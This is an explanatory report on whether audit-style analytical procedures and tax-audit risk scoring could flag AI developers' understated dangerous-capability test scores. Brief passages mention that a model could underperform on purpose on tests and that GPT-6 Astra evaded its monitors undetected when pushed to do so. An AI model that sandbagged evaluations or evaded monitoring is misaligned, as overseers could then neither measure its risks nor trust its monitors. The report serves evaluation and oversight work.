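# Analytical procedures in financial auditing and risk-scored tax audits as precedents for flagging AI developers' reports

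## How auditors, tax agencies and readers of AI reports check figures they did not produce

An analytical procedure is an audit test that compares a reported figure, such as a company's revenue for the year, with a prediction based on plausible relationships among other data. Financial auditors use these tests to decide where to look more closely. Similarly, tax agencies receive far more returns than they can examine, so they use computer scores to help choose which few to examine. Both practices exist because people have reasons to misstate the figures they report about themselves. A company's managers may want profits to look higher than they were, and a taxpayer may want income to look lower. Auditors and tax examiners did not produce these figures and cannot redo all the work behind them.

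Companies that build advanced AI models now also publish figures about themselves, including scores on tests of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. One proposal would check these scores using the auditors' method, by predicting a score from the model's general ability and asking questions if the published score is far below the prediction. Whether this is likely to work depends on how well the method has worked for auditors and tax agencies, and on how closely an AI company's report resembles a set of accounts or a tax return.

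### The basic terms in a small example

Suppose the owner of a car park pays an attendant to run it. Each evening the attendant hands over the cash with a note of the total, which is the reported figure. The owner was not there, but a counter at the gate recorded 100 cars, and parking costs $5, so the owner expects $500. This is the *expectation*, the checker's own prediction of the reported figure from other information. The attendant reported $430, so the *difference*, the reported figure minus the expectation, is −$70. Some drivers turn round at the gate and leave without paying, so the owner has decided to accept any gap of up to $50 without further inquiry. This limit is the *investigation threshold*. The $70 gap exceeds it and produces a *flag*, a signal that the note deserves follow-up.

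If the attendant pocketed the $70 or miscounted, the note contains a *misstatement*, a reported figure that is wrong through error or intent. But if 14 of the cars belonged to people who pay by the month, the note is correct and the flag is a *false alarm*. A *miss* is a misstatement that isn't flagged. For example, the attendant keeps $40, and the owner doesn't ask about it because the gap is under the threshold.

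The chance that a flag is right depends on the *base rate*, the share of all reports that are misstated. Suppose the attendant misstates 10 notes out of 250, a base rate of 4 percent. The check flags 8 of those 10, along with one in ten of the 240 correct notes, so 8 of its 32 flags are right. If a different attendant misstates 100 notes out of 250, the same check yields 80 correct flags and 15 false alarms. A flag is right one time in four with the first attendant and about five times in six with the second. The owner cannot work out the base rate from the flags alone. To learn it, the owner would have to find out what really happened on some of the days, for instance by standing at the gate on days picked at random.

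### One auditor, one client

A financial auditor works on one client at a time and sees a great deal. The auditor can read ledgers and contracts, count stock, question staff and write to the client's bank to confirm a balance. Companies routinely share sensitive information with their auditors under carefully controlled terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out in arguing for similar arrangements in AI. An analytical procedure is thus one tool among several, and when a difference looks odd the auditor can usually go to the documents behind it. (The international standard on these tests is itself under revision: the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), has asked for comments by 15 December.)

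Auditors cannot fine anyone, but they can withhold a clean opinion on a client's accounts, which lenders and investors take seriously. However, the client normally pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid displeasing it.

### One agency, millions of returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), by contrast, audits few of the returns it receives. According to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026), the agency processed almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and closed 497,621 audits of returns of all types. By then, it had examined 0.36 percent of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023, or about one in 280. The rate was 7.9 percent for people who reported income of $10 million or more. Most audits are also fairly light, and the IRS conducted 81 percent of those it closed in fiscal 2025 by mail.

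The IRS accepts most returns as filed and selects others for review by computerized screening or random sampling, according to its *Compliance presence* page. The best-known screen is the discriminant function (DIF) score, which ranks returns by their likelihood of a significant tax change. The score does not itself start an audit. In the process described in GAO's *IRS' Return Selection Process* (1999), experienced staff first read the high-scoring returns and could still accept them as filed.

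The IRS can check much of what people earn against reports from third parties, without having to predict it. Employers, banks and others sent it 4.5 billion reports of payments in fiscal 2025. When a taxpayer's figure differs from an employer's, the agency contacts the taxpayer. It closed 987,460 such cases that year, about twice the number of its audits. Statistical scores are most useful for income that no third party reports, such as a plumber's cash jobs.

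Unlike auditors, the IRS can also assess additional tax and penalties and investigate crimes. Its criminal investigators completed 2,850 cases in the same year.

### What an AI developer reports

In a developer's report, an AI company states its own test results. The usual form is a system card, released with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It has sections on catastrophic risks, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's own welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic also periodically issues a broader report covering all its models. The latest, *Risk Report* (2026), was published in August with some passages redacted. The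 law now also requires some disclosures.

The scores at issue come from several kinds of dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can do something harmful. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, on which human experts average 0.221. It also attempted two long tasks that required a complete plan for acquiring a pathogen. Specialists in biological and chemical defence worked through catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes another method, in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without a model, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

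Developers judge the results against thresholds they set in advance. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* quotes the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks, which covers, among other things, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

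The main reason to think a developer might gain from a low score is that crossing a threshold costs money. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the resulting measures, including stricter isolation of the model inside the company, encryption of its stored copies and a review before internal use. OpenAI also added monitoring to all outside use in which the model operates tools, and acknowledged a significant computing cost. Customers notice the effects too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a weaker model answers queries on some sensitive topics, and that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. For the current models, organizations must apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

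Developers have incentives to report high scores as well as low ones. A high cyber score can help market a model, and Anthropic's June announcement promoted Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. OpenAI declared the Critical rating itself, and Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached the lower weapons threshold. The incentive to report low scores is real, but it is weak evidence about any particular score.

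A score can also be too low without any dishonesty. The testers may prompt the model badly, or the model may refuse to answer. Anthropic found several of its biology tests prone to refusals and took some of the published scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards. A model could even underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do so undetected. For a dangerous-capability score, the most important misstatement is a figure well below what the model can do when competent testers try hard to elicit the ability.

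### What a reader of the report can see

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, so for most results readers depend on the developer's own choice and description of the tests. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers can rarely tell from such information what the exact conditions of a test were, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When developers do give assessors more access, they can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

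Outsiders often cannot repeat a test, because companies usually keep the version of a model without safeguards to themselves. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), for example, instead estimated dangerous knowledge of chemistry with about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards, and acknowledged that testing the unrestricted model would have been ideal.

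Some recent work aims to make the published record easier to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes labeling any score that comes only from the model's developer, which at least shows readers where nobody else has reported a result. Some outsiders already examine the reports in detail. For example, *Review of the CB risk determination* examines Anthropic's chemical and biological finding for Mythos 5.1.

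A few outside organizations get more access than ordinary readers. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, received Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and ten business days of access to the model. That is substantial, but the work concerned the automation of AI research, not weapons, and METR specified that it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Earlier, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR had answers to more than two dozen questions about that report, while ordinary readers had only the report itself.

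### The proposal

To run the check, a reader would start with a measure of each model's general ability. Using models whose scores on a given dangerous-capability test are already known, the reader would estimate how that score usually rises with general ability, and from that the score to expect from the new model. The reader would flag the report if the published score fell below the expected score by more than the investigation threshold. A flag would lead to questions for the developer or a repeat of the test by someone else, but it would not establish that the score was wrong.

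The idea has some empirical support. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by Ruan and colleagues, who found that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores accounted for around 80 percent of the variation across many models and was predictive across a wide range of tasks. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests how well models forecast events in simulated worlds, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that merges many benchmarks into one figure per model. But an individual model's rank moved by as much as 13 places when the prompts changed, which is a serious limitation because the proposal concerns one model at a time. The link could well be weaker for dangerous capabilities, such as virology, than for forecasting.

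The virology test illustrates how the check would work. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 and its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored 159.46. On the virology test, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. A rise in general ability with no gain in virology might prompt a question, but these differences are too small to support a conclusion. The error ranges of the two index values mostly overlap, and an update to the test software alone raised Mythos 5's virology score from 0.56 to 0.59.

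Anthropic calculated that index from its own internal benchmark results, so an expectation based on it would rest on figures from the company being checked. An outside measure would be better. Still, a developer sells its models on their general ability, so understating that ability in order to make a low danger score look normal would hurt its sales. False alarms would most obviously arise when a developer has deliberately kept virology papers out of its training data. Its model could score far below the expected level even though its report was correct.

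The check also does not cover everything that matters in a report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 on many tests. It still places the model below the higher weapons threshold, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company considered disqualifying. That placement is a judgement about what the results mean, so there is no single number to predict.

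### How the settings compare

| | Financial auditor | Tax agency (IRS) | Reader of an AI developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reporters | One client at a time | Almost 162.8 million individual returns a year | A handful of leading companies, some with several reports a year |
| Access | Ledgers, contracts, staff, confirmations from banks | The return and third-party reports; books and records in some audits | Published results; for a few outsiders, limited access to the model and staff |
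| Power | Can withhold a clean opinion | Can assess tax and penalties and open criminal investigations | Can ask questions and publish criticism |
| Is the truth ever learned? | Often, for the items the auditor tests | Roughly, for the returns it audits | Seldom |

There are few AI developers, so a checker could follow up every flag, which the IRS could never do. But the small number also means there are few past reports from which to learn what a normal difference looks like.

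The last row of the table is probably the most important. Even a completed tax audit only approximates the truth. In fiscal 2025, only 2.5 percent of audited taxpayers disagreed with the examiner, but according to IRS figures their cases involved $12.6 billion of the $26.8 billion in additional tax that examiners recommended. Still, the agency gets some answer for every return it audits, and over the years it can count how often its scores led examiners to a problem.

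With AI, it is easier to show that a published score is too low than to show that it is accurate. If a competent outside tester gets a much higher score from the same model on the same test, the published score was too low. If the outsider also gets a low score, the model may lack the ability, or both testers may have failed to bring it out. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A checker could therefore confirm some correct flags but would struggle to identify false alarms, so it would be hard to say how often a flag is right.

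## How auditors build an expectation

How often a flag is right depends partly on the quality of the expectation behind it. The car park owner could predict takings easily, with a counter at the gate and one price for every car. An auditor predicting a company's revenue or wage bill usually has rougher information, some of it from the company itself. Auditing standards therefore set conditions an expectation must meet before the auditor can rely on it as evidence.

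### What ISA 520 requires

Many countries base their auditing rules on the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and ISA 520 covers analytical procedures. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) closely follows the international text in its local version, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 520, Analytical Procedures* (2026).

Auditors use these procedures throughout an audit. During planning, they look for places where a misstatement is likely, and near the end they check that the accounts as a whole fit what they have learned about the company. In between, they may use a comparison as direct evidence about a particular figure. Auditors call this a *substantive* analytical procedure, and the conditions below apply to it.

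The auditor starts by choosing a suitable relationship. Analytical procedures generally work best on large volumes of transactions that are predictable over time, and the auditor assumes that a past relationship continues unless there is a known reason why it would not. Even a crude model may be enough. If a company had a known number of employees on fixed pay all year, the auditor can estimate the total wage bill very accurately by multiplying the two. XRB also gives the example of an apartment building, where the number of apartments, the rents and the vacancy rate together predict rental income. If the auditor has verified these inputs, the prediction can be persuasive enough to replace a check of individual leases. A comparison of profit margins gives weaker support for a revenue figure and is mainly useful alongside other tests.

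In many public bodies, revenue has little to do with spending, so an auditor can't predict one from the other and might instead look at the cost per kilometre of road built. Weak internal controls are another reason for caution in predicting figures. If a company processes its sales orders carelessly, the auditor may do better to examine individual unpaid invoices than to predict their total.

The next condition is reliable data. The auditor has to consider where the information came from, whether it is comparable, what it was meant for, and what controls the company had over its preparation. Some companies budget for what they expect to happen, but others set targets to motivate their staff, and a target is a poor basis for an expectation even if the company compiled it carefully. Industry averages may not be comparable with the figures of a company that makes a specialized product.

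The expectation must also be precise enough for the auditor to detect a misstatement that, alone or combined with others, could matter to readers of the accounts. How precise it can be depends heavily on the account. Profit margins tend to be steadier from year to year than spending on research or advertising, which managers can raise or cut at will. Interest is even easier to predict, because the auditor can often calculate it from the size of a loan and the interest rate. Detailed data also make the expectation more precise, as the hotel example below shows. The auditor must then set a threshold and investigate any difference between the expected and recorded amounts that exceeds it.

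ISA 520 contains no numerical test of precision, such as a maximum margin of error. Auditors must judge for themselves whether an expectation is precise enough, so two competent auditors could reasonably disagree.

### What the 2026 draft would change

The revision the IAASB released for comment in August would tighten several of these conditions. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) summarizes the changes in its consultation paper, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026).

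The current standard defines only analytical procedures in general, a term that covers anything from a glance at last year's sales to a statistical model. The draft separately defines a substantive analytical procedure by its purpose, which is to detect a material misstatement in a specific part of the accounts. An auditor could still use a looser comparison alongside other tests to add to the total evidence, but could not present it as a substantive analytical procedure.

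Auditors must currently develop an expectation and evaluate whether it is precise enough. The draft would require them to develop one that is precise enough to detect a misstatement, using reliable information and a plausible and predictable relationship. It would also cap the threshold for investigating differences and strengthen the duty to investigate them.

A companion draft on audit evidence, ISA 500, applies to the information auditors use to build an expectation. It would require them to *evaluate* the reliability of that information, which they now only have to consider. They might look at qualities such as accuracy, completeness, authenticity, credibility and freedom from bias. They would also have to back up their view by testing the company's controls over the information or by some other check.

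The revision would still limit how far auditors can rely on an expectation, even a well-built one, for the most serious risks of misstatement, which they label "significant". An auditor who responds to such a risk without testing the company's controls must check individual items. AUASB reports that this is because the IAASB considers substantive analytical procedures insufficient by themselves for a significant risk.

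None of this is likely to affect audits soon. The IAASB is still collecting comments, and according to AUASB the final standards would apply only to accounting periods beginning at least about 18 months after approval. XRB's *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026) anticipates more consistent audits but also extra work in some cases, with proportionately higher costs for small firms.

### The stalled American proposal

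In the United States, audits of listed companies follow a separate standard, AS 2305, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In June 2024, the board proposed replacing it, noting that it had not changed significantly since 1989 (PCAOB, 2024).

The board's inspectors had seen some auditors fail to develop a precise enough expectation, and some never determine how large a difference would require investigation, according to *Chair Williams' Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures*. Williams, then the board's chair, argued that these auditors very likely lacked sufficient evidence for their opinion on the accounts. The statement does not give the share of audits with these problems.

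The proposed standard would have set out the steps in a clearer order and required the auditor to determine whether a difference was a misstatement. Some accountants supported the aim but disliked the drafting. TXCPA's *PCAOB Substantive Analytical Procedures* (2024), a response from a committee of Texas accountants, warned that removing examples and descriptive language would make the standard less clear and practice less consistent.

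The proposal now appears to be dormant. After a change of leadership, the board removed nearly every project from its pending list. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) identified a project on audit technology as the only one carried over from the 2025 agenda. A revival is possible, because the board then asked the public what it should work on next, including whether to return to some projects it had set aside, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Seeks Public Input on Standard Setting Priorities for the First Time* (2026). US auditors still use the old AS 2305.

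### Four methods, from weak to strong

Suppose an auditor is checking the room revenue of a 120-room hotel, which reports $4,900,000 for the year. The auditor could build an expectation in four ways, which differ in how much information about the current year they use.

The weakest method is to use *last year's figure*. The hotel earned $4,800,000 last year, so this year's reported figure is about 2 percent ($100,000) higher, which looks like ordinary growth. But the method assumes that nothing important has changed, and a manager can hide a bad year by reporting slightly more than last year's figure.

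A *ratio* ties the reported figure to another figure from the same year. Last year the hotel paid its housekeepers $960,000, or 20 percent of room revenue. This year it paid them $970,000. At the same ratio, revenue should be $4,850,000, which is only $50,000 from the reported figure. But the ratio can change for reasons unrelated to the error the auditor is looking for. Here, the housekeepers got a pay rise, so the wage bill and the expectation both went up even though they cleaned fewer rooms than last year.

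A *reasonableness test* builds the figure from the things that produce it. For a hotel, these are the number of rooms, the share of them that guests occupy, and the nightly rate. The hotel was open all year, average occupancy was 70 percent, and the average price on its published rate list was $150:

120 rooms × 365 nights × 0.70 × $150 = $4,599,000

The difference is now $301,000, or more than 6 percent of the expectation. The car park gate count and the payroll and apartment examples in ISA 520 are all tests of this kind. This kind of test is usually stronger than a ratio because the auditor can check each input separately and explain why the result should equal revenue.

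The fourth method is *regression*, which uses past data to estimate how the reported figure usually moves with one or more other quantities. Its main advantage is that it also measures how much the figure normally differs from the prediction. The other methods give a difference of $50,000 or $301,000 but don't show whether a difference of that size is unusual.

In this example, the two weaker methods gave the smallest differences because both missed a fall in business, which made the hotel's figure look more normal than it was. Close agreement between an expectation and a reported figure therefore doesn't show that the method is good.

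### How monthly and site-level data sharpen the test

The calculation above is wrong because hotels charge more when they are busy, and multiplying one annual average by another ignores this. Suppose occupancy was 80 percent at $170 a night in the summer half of the year, and 60 percent at $130 in the winter half. The simple averages are still 70 percent and $150. But each half has 21,900 available room-nights, so the auditor should expect $2,978,400 in summer and $1,708,200 in winter, or $4,686,600 in total. About $213,000 of the original difference remains, and the other $88,000 came from multiplying the annual averages.

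| Method | Expectation | Difference from the reported $4,900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's figure | $4,800,000 | $100,000 |
| Ratio to housekeeping wages | $4,850,000 | $50,000 |
| Reasonableness test, annual averages | $4,599,000 | $301,000 |
| Reasonableness test, two seasons | $4,686,600 | $213,400 |

Splitting the year also shows where the difference lies. The hotel reported $2,980,000 for the summer half, almost exactly as expected, and $1,920,000 for the winter half, about $212,000 more than expected. The auditor then looks at single months and finds that the hotel reported $490,000 for December. At 60 percent occupancy and $130 a night, December should have brought in about $290,000. Even with every room full every night at that price, the hotel would have earned only $483,600.

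An annual gap of 4 or 5 percent could have many innocent explanations. It is much harder to explain a month in which the hotel seems to have earned more than it could have. Very high prices over New Year, for example, might explain it, but the auditor knows exactly what to ask about.

The same applies to companies with many sites. If an auditor tests only the combined revenue of an owner's ten similar hotels, an extra $200,000 at one of them is about 0.4 percent of the total, and nobody would notice it. It is about 4 percent of that hotel's annual revenue and 69 percent of its December revenue. ISA 520 notes that these procedures may be more effective on individual sections of a business than on the accounts as a whole. However, testing ten hotels for each of twelve months means 120 comparisons, and a few will look odd by chance.

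### Regression and the STAR method

To use regression on the hotel, the auditor collects the room revenue for each of the previous 36 months. For each month, the auditor also multiplies the room-nights sold by the listed price. The simplest model is a straight line:

R = a + bX + e

R is the month's revenue, X is the room-nights sold multiplied by the listed price, and e is the part of revenue that the line does not explain. The software calculates the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared values of e. Suppose a = $5,000 and b = 0.98. The hotel would then typically collect 98 percent of the listed value, because some guests get discounts, plus about $5,000 a month from sources such as cancellation fees. The expectation for December is $5,000 + 0.98 × $290,160, or about $289,400.

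Suppose also that the unexplained part is typically about $12,000 in either direction (its standard deviation). The December difference of about $200,600 is almost 17 times that, so chance can't plausibly explain it. A difference of $10,000 in another month would be ordinary.

Monthly data are also useful because a false entry is larger relative to the typical error for a month than for a year. If the monthly errors are independent, they partly cancel over a year, and the typical error for the whole year is $12,000 times the square root of 12, or about $42,000. A false entry of $40,000 would be smaller than that, but more than three times the typical error for a single month.

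The best-known version of this approach in auditing is STAR (Statistical Technique for Analytical Review), which Kenneth Stringer and Trevor Stewart of the accounting firm Deloitte Haskins & Sells described at length in *Statistical Techniques for Analytical Review in Auditing* (1986). The auditor proposes quantities that should be related to the account, and the software keeps those that improve the prediction, usually using about three years of monthly figures that the firm has already audited. The program then checks for problems that would make the regression unreliable, such as a break in the relationship partway through the period or errors that follow a pattern from one month to the next. If the model passes, it predicts each month of the current year from that year's inputs. The auditor enters the amount of error that would matter and the level of assurance needed, and the program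 identifies the months that need investigation.

STAR makes the auditor's reasoning explicit, and another auditor can repeat it. But it depends on the business having stayed much the same. If the hotel added a wing or joined a booking website last spring, the earlier months may be a poor guide. Three years of monthly data also provide only 36 observations, enough for a model with a few inputs but not for one with many. The shortage would be worse for a regression on AI test scores, since few comparable AI models exist. No statistical technique can correct for inputs that the client has falsified along with the figure under test.

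### Why the inputs should come from someone else

An expectation tests the reported figure only if the two could disagree. An auditor might take the hotel's average nightly rate from a summary prepared by the accounts department. Hotels normally calculate this rate by dividing room revenue by room-nights sold, so reported revenue of $4,900,000 and 30,660 room-nights give a rate of $159.82. The auditor multiplies the rate by the room-nights, gets $4,900,000 back, and concludes that the revenue is exactly as expected. The two figures would also have matched if the hotel had reported $6 million.

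Most cases are less obvious than this. The person who invents a sale may also have access to the hotel's booking system and add a matching guest. A commercial laundry's invoices for bed linen would give an auditor better evidence, because the laundry has no reason to bill for unused sheets and anyone trying to deceive the auditor would need its help.

Under ISA 520, information may be more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the company, as XRB puts it, but an auditor can also use data prepared by management if satisfied that management prepared them properly. In papers for a March meeting, AUASB (2026) staff wanted the international board to consider adding guidance that the source data should be produced independently of the figures under test. They also questioned whether relying on a company's own budgets is consistent with independent assurance. The American proposal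 of 2024 would have more explicitly required auditors to obtain outside information when a company's figures depend on information from third parties.

Completely independent data is often impractical to get, because only the company may know how many units it made or how many hours its staff worked. A reasonable compromise is to use records from a department with no stake in the figure and to test the controls over those records. For example, a warehouse's shipping log is better evidence about sales than a spreadsheet from the sales director, whose bonus depends on the sales figure.

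### The pull of the reported figure

Independent data don't help much if the auditor adjusts the expectation to fit the company's reported figure. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, and experiments have found it in auditors.

In *Mitigating the Consequences of Anchoring in Auditor Judgments* (1982), William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker gave auditors a company's audited results for earlier years and an unaudited figure for the current year, which varied between groups. They then asked what range of values the auditors would accept without investigation. Each group's range shifted toward the unaudited figure it had seen, even though the earlier results were the same for all groups. James Heintz and Gwendolyn White also found that auditors' judgments moved toward the client's figure in *Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*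 (1989).

These were paper exercises, and auditors on real engagements have more information and more to lose from a mistake. But they also see the client's figures constantly, so the pull toward those figures could be at least as strong in practice.

Even a moderate pull toward the reported figure can change whether an auditor investigates. In the hotel example, the careful expectation was about $4.69 million, which was about $213,000 below the reported $4.9 million. If the auditor had read the hotel's accounts first and drifted halfway toward the reported figure, the difference would have shrunk to about $107,000. With an investigation threshold of $150,000, the auditor would not have flagged it. The drift always makes the difference smaller, so it leads to misses more than to false alarms.

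The simplest remedy is for the auditor to write down the expectation before looking at the reported figure. A regression with inputs chosen in advance has a similar effect, because its prediction does not use the current year's reported figure. The auditor could still undermine this safeguard by trying several models and keeping the one whose prediction is closest to the client's figure.

### Comparing revenue with floor space and staff

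Some of the most useful independent inputs are not financial. ACCA's *Analytical procedures*, a teaching article from an accountancy body, explains expectations with the example of a retailer, whose sales should bear some relation to the floor area of its shops. Such measures are often harder to falsify than an accounting entry, such as a fictitious sale that a manager can record in a few minutes. Anyone can visit a shop to check that it exists, and the people who count buildings and staff often work outside the accounts department.

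In *Using Nonfinancial Measures to Assess Fraud Risk*, Joseph Brazel, Keith Jones and Mark Zimbelman (2009) tested the idea on companies that US regulators had accused of misstating their accounts. They matched each company with a competitor that had faced no such accusation. For each company, they subtracted the growth in non-financial measures, such as facilities or employees, from the growth in reported revenue. A large positive result means that reported revenue grew much faster than the company's operations.

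At the fraudulent companies, revenue growth exceeded growth in non-financial measures of capacity by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with about 11 points at the competitors. This gap helped identify fraud even after the researchers accounted for other known warning signs. One of their examples was Del Global Technologies, a maker of medical imaging equipment, which reported strong revenue growth in a year when its numbers of employees and dealers both fell.

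This is good evidence that such comparisons are informative about fraud, and it comes from actual companies, unlike the anchoring experiments. It is weaker evidence of how well they would work for an auditor in practice. The honest competitors also had a positive gap, since a company can raise its prices, outsource work or become more productive. The study covered only frauds that regulators had discovered, which may have been the cruder ones. Most importantly, it paired each fraudulent company with an honest competitor, so half of its sample was fraudulent. Fraud is far rarer among ordinary companies, so an auditor who flagged every company with a gap of 30 points would get many more false alarms for each fraud detected than the matched sample suggests.

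## How auditors and fraud researchers set the investigation threshold

The gap that Brazel, Jones and Zimbelman measured between revenue growth and non-financial growth can only be used to flag companies if there is a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 30 percentage points to 15 would catch more frauds but also flag more honest companies. An auditor faces the same choice whenever they compare an account with its expected value. The choice depends on two amounts that are easy to confuse: how large an error would matter to people who read the accounts, and how large a difference chance alone would produce if the accounts were correct.

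### How large an error matters

An error is *material* if it could plausibly change a decision someone makes using the accounts, such as whether to lend the company money. ISA 320, the international standard on materiality, leaves the amount to the auditor's judgement but gives 5 percent of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer. The auditor of a furniture maker that earns about $14 million before tax might therefore set materiality at $700,000. A much smaller error could still be material if, for instance, it hid that the company had broken a condition of its bank loan.

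If the auditor designed every test to find errors of $700,000, several smaller ones could get through and add up. Three overstatements of $300,000 in different accounts would raise profit by $900,000. The auditor therefore plans the work around a lower amount, called *performance materiality*, which leaves some room for errors that the tests miss. Audit firms commonly set it at between half and three quarters of materiality, and toward the lower end for clients with a history of errors. For the furniture maker, the auditor chooses $500,000. (The IAASB plans to start revising ISA 320 in 2027, so these rules may change too.)

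### The cap in the 2026 draft

The current ISA 520 and the British version from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) let the auditor choose the investigation threshold and set no explicit upper limit. Under the guidance, the threshold should be tied to materiality and should be smaller where the risk of misstatement is higher. But an auditor who uses a rule of thumb, such as investigating any difference of more than 10 percent, can easily end up with a threshold that is far too high. For the furniture maker's wage bill of about $20 million, a 10 percent threshold is $2 million, or four times performance materiality.

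The draft revision would prevent this. According to the AUASB's summary, auditors would have to set a threshold no higher than performance materiality and investigate any difference above that threshold to determine whether a misstatement exists. The IAASB is surveying investors, lenders and other users of accounts on four topics, including the threshold.

In March, AUASB staff suggested two further safeguards. The first was that auditors should lower the threshold when they split data into parts. If an auditor tests wages month by month and accepts a gap of up to $500,000 each time, the company could understate wages by $490,000 every month, or almost $5.9 million over the year, without being flagged. The second was that auditors should not raise the threshold after seeing the differences. An auditor who finds a gap of $450,000 against a threshold of $400,000 may be tempted to decide that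 $500,000 was reasonable. Both suggestions seem sensible, but neither appears in AUASB's August summary of the draft.

### How large a difference chance produces

A cap based on materiality does not depend on how accurate the expectation is. Suppose the furniture maker's true wage bill is $20 million, but the company reports $19.5 million because it wrongly recorded $500,000 of pay as part of the cost of a new workshop. The auditor's expectation, built from staff numbers and pay rates, has a *standard error* (the typical size of its error) of $200,000, or 1 percent of the wage bill.

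If the auditor sets the threshold at $500,000, the highest the draft would allow, the test will miss this misstatement half the time. The expectation is as likely to be below $20 million as above it. Whenever it is below, the difference from the reported $19.5 million is less than $500,000 and the auditor accepts the figure. A more accurate expectation would not help, because it would still fall below $20 million half the time. With this threshold and a standard error of $200,000, the test would catch a misstatement of about $830,000 95 percent of the time, and smaller ones less often.

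To catch the $500,000 misstatement 95 percent of the time, the auditor has to lower the threshold by 1.645 standard errors, assuming that the expectation's errors follow the usual bell curve:

$500,000 − 1.645 × $200,000 = $171,000

However, an expectation with a typical error of $200,000 will often be wrong by more than $171,000 in either direction, even when the company's figure is right. An auditor who used this test would have to investigate about 39 of every 100 correct accounts.

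A better expectation solves this problem. If the auditor can halve the standard error to $100,000, for example by using monthly staff numbers for each site, the threshold becomes:

$500,000 − 1.645 × $100,000 = $335,500

The test still catches the misstatement 95 percent of the time, but the threshold is now more than three standard errors from zero, so fewer than one correct account in 1,000 would exceed it by chance. An auditor should therefore make the expectation more precise before making the threshold stricter, because a stricter threshold on a rough expectation mostly produces extra work.

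By the same arithmetic, an expectation is precise enough to keep both misses and false alarms at 5 percent only if its standard error is no more than performance materiality divided by 3.6. For the furniture maker, this limit is about $139,000.

That standard is hard to meet for a large account. Suppose the company's revenue is $150 million and the auditor can predict it with a standard error of 1 percent, which would be impressive. That error is $1.5 million, or three times performance materiality. Even with the threshold at its cap of $500,000, the test would flag about 74 percent of correct revenue figures. The auditor would have to split revenue into smaller parts or rely on other tests. Splitting creates more chances for a false alarm, since twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, produce at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years when all the figures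 are correct.

Actual business data also contain more extreme values than a normal distribution. A strike or a large one-off order can put a correct figure several standard errors from the expectation, so auditors should expect more false alarms than these calculations suggest.

### How often a flag is right

As the car park example showed, the chance that a flag is right depends on the base rate. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

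P(misstated, given a flag) = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of misstated accounts that the test flags, and f is the share of correct accounts that it flags. Suppose 5 percent of accounts are misstated, and the test flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the correct ones. Out of 2,000 accounts, 100 are misstated and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 correct accounts. So 80 of the 175 flagged accounts, or about 46 percent, are misstated.

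The test catches four misstatements in five and wrongly flags one correct account in 20. When 5 percent of accounts are misstated, a flag raises the chance that an account is misstated from 5 percent to 46 percent, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 percent. The same test's flags would be right about 14 percent of the time if only 1 percent of accounts were misstated, and 80 percent of the time if 20 percent were.

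The formula also shows the effect of precision in the wage example. The table assumes that 5 percent of companies misstate their wages, each by $500,000.

| Standard error | Threshold | Misstatements missed | Correct accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $500,000 | 50% | 1% | 68% |
| $200,000 | $171,000 | 5% | 39% | 11% |
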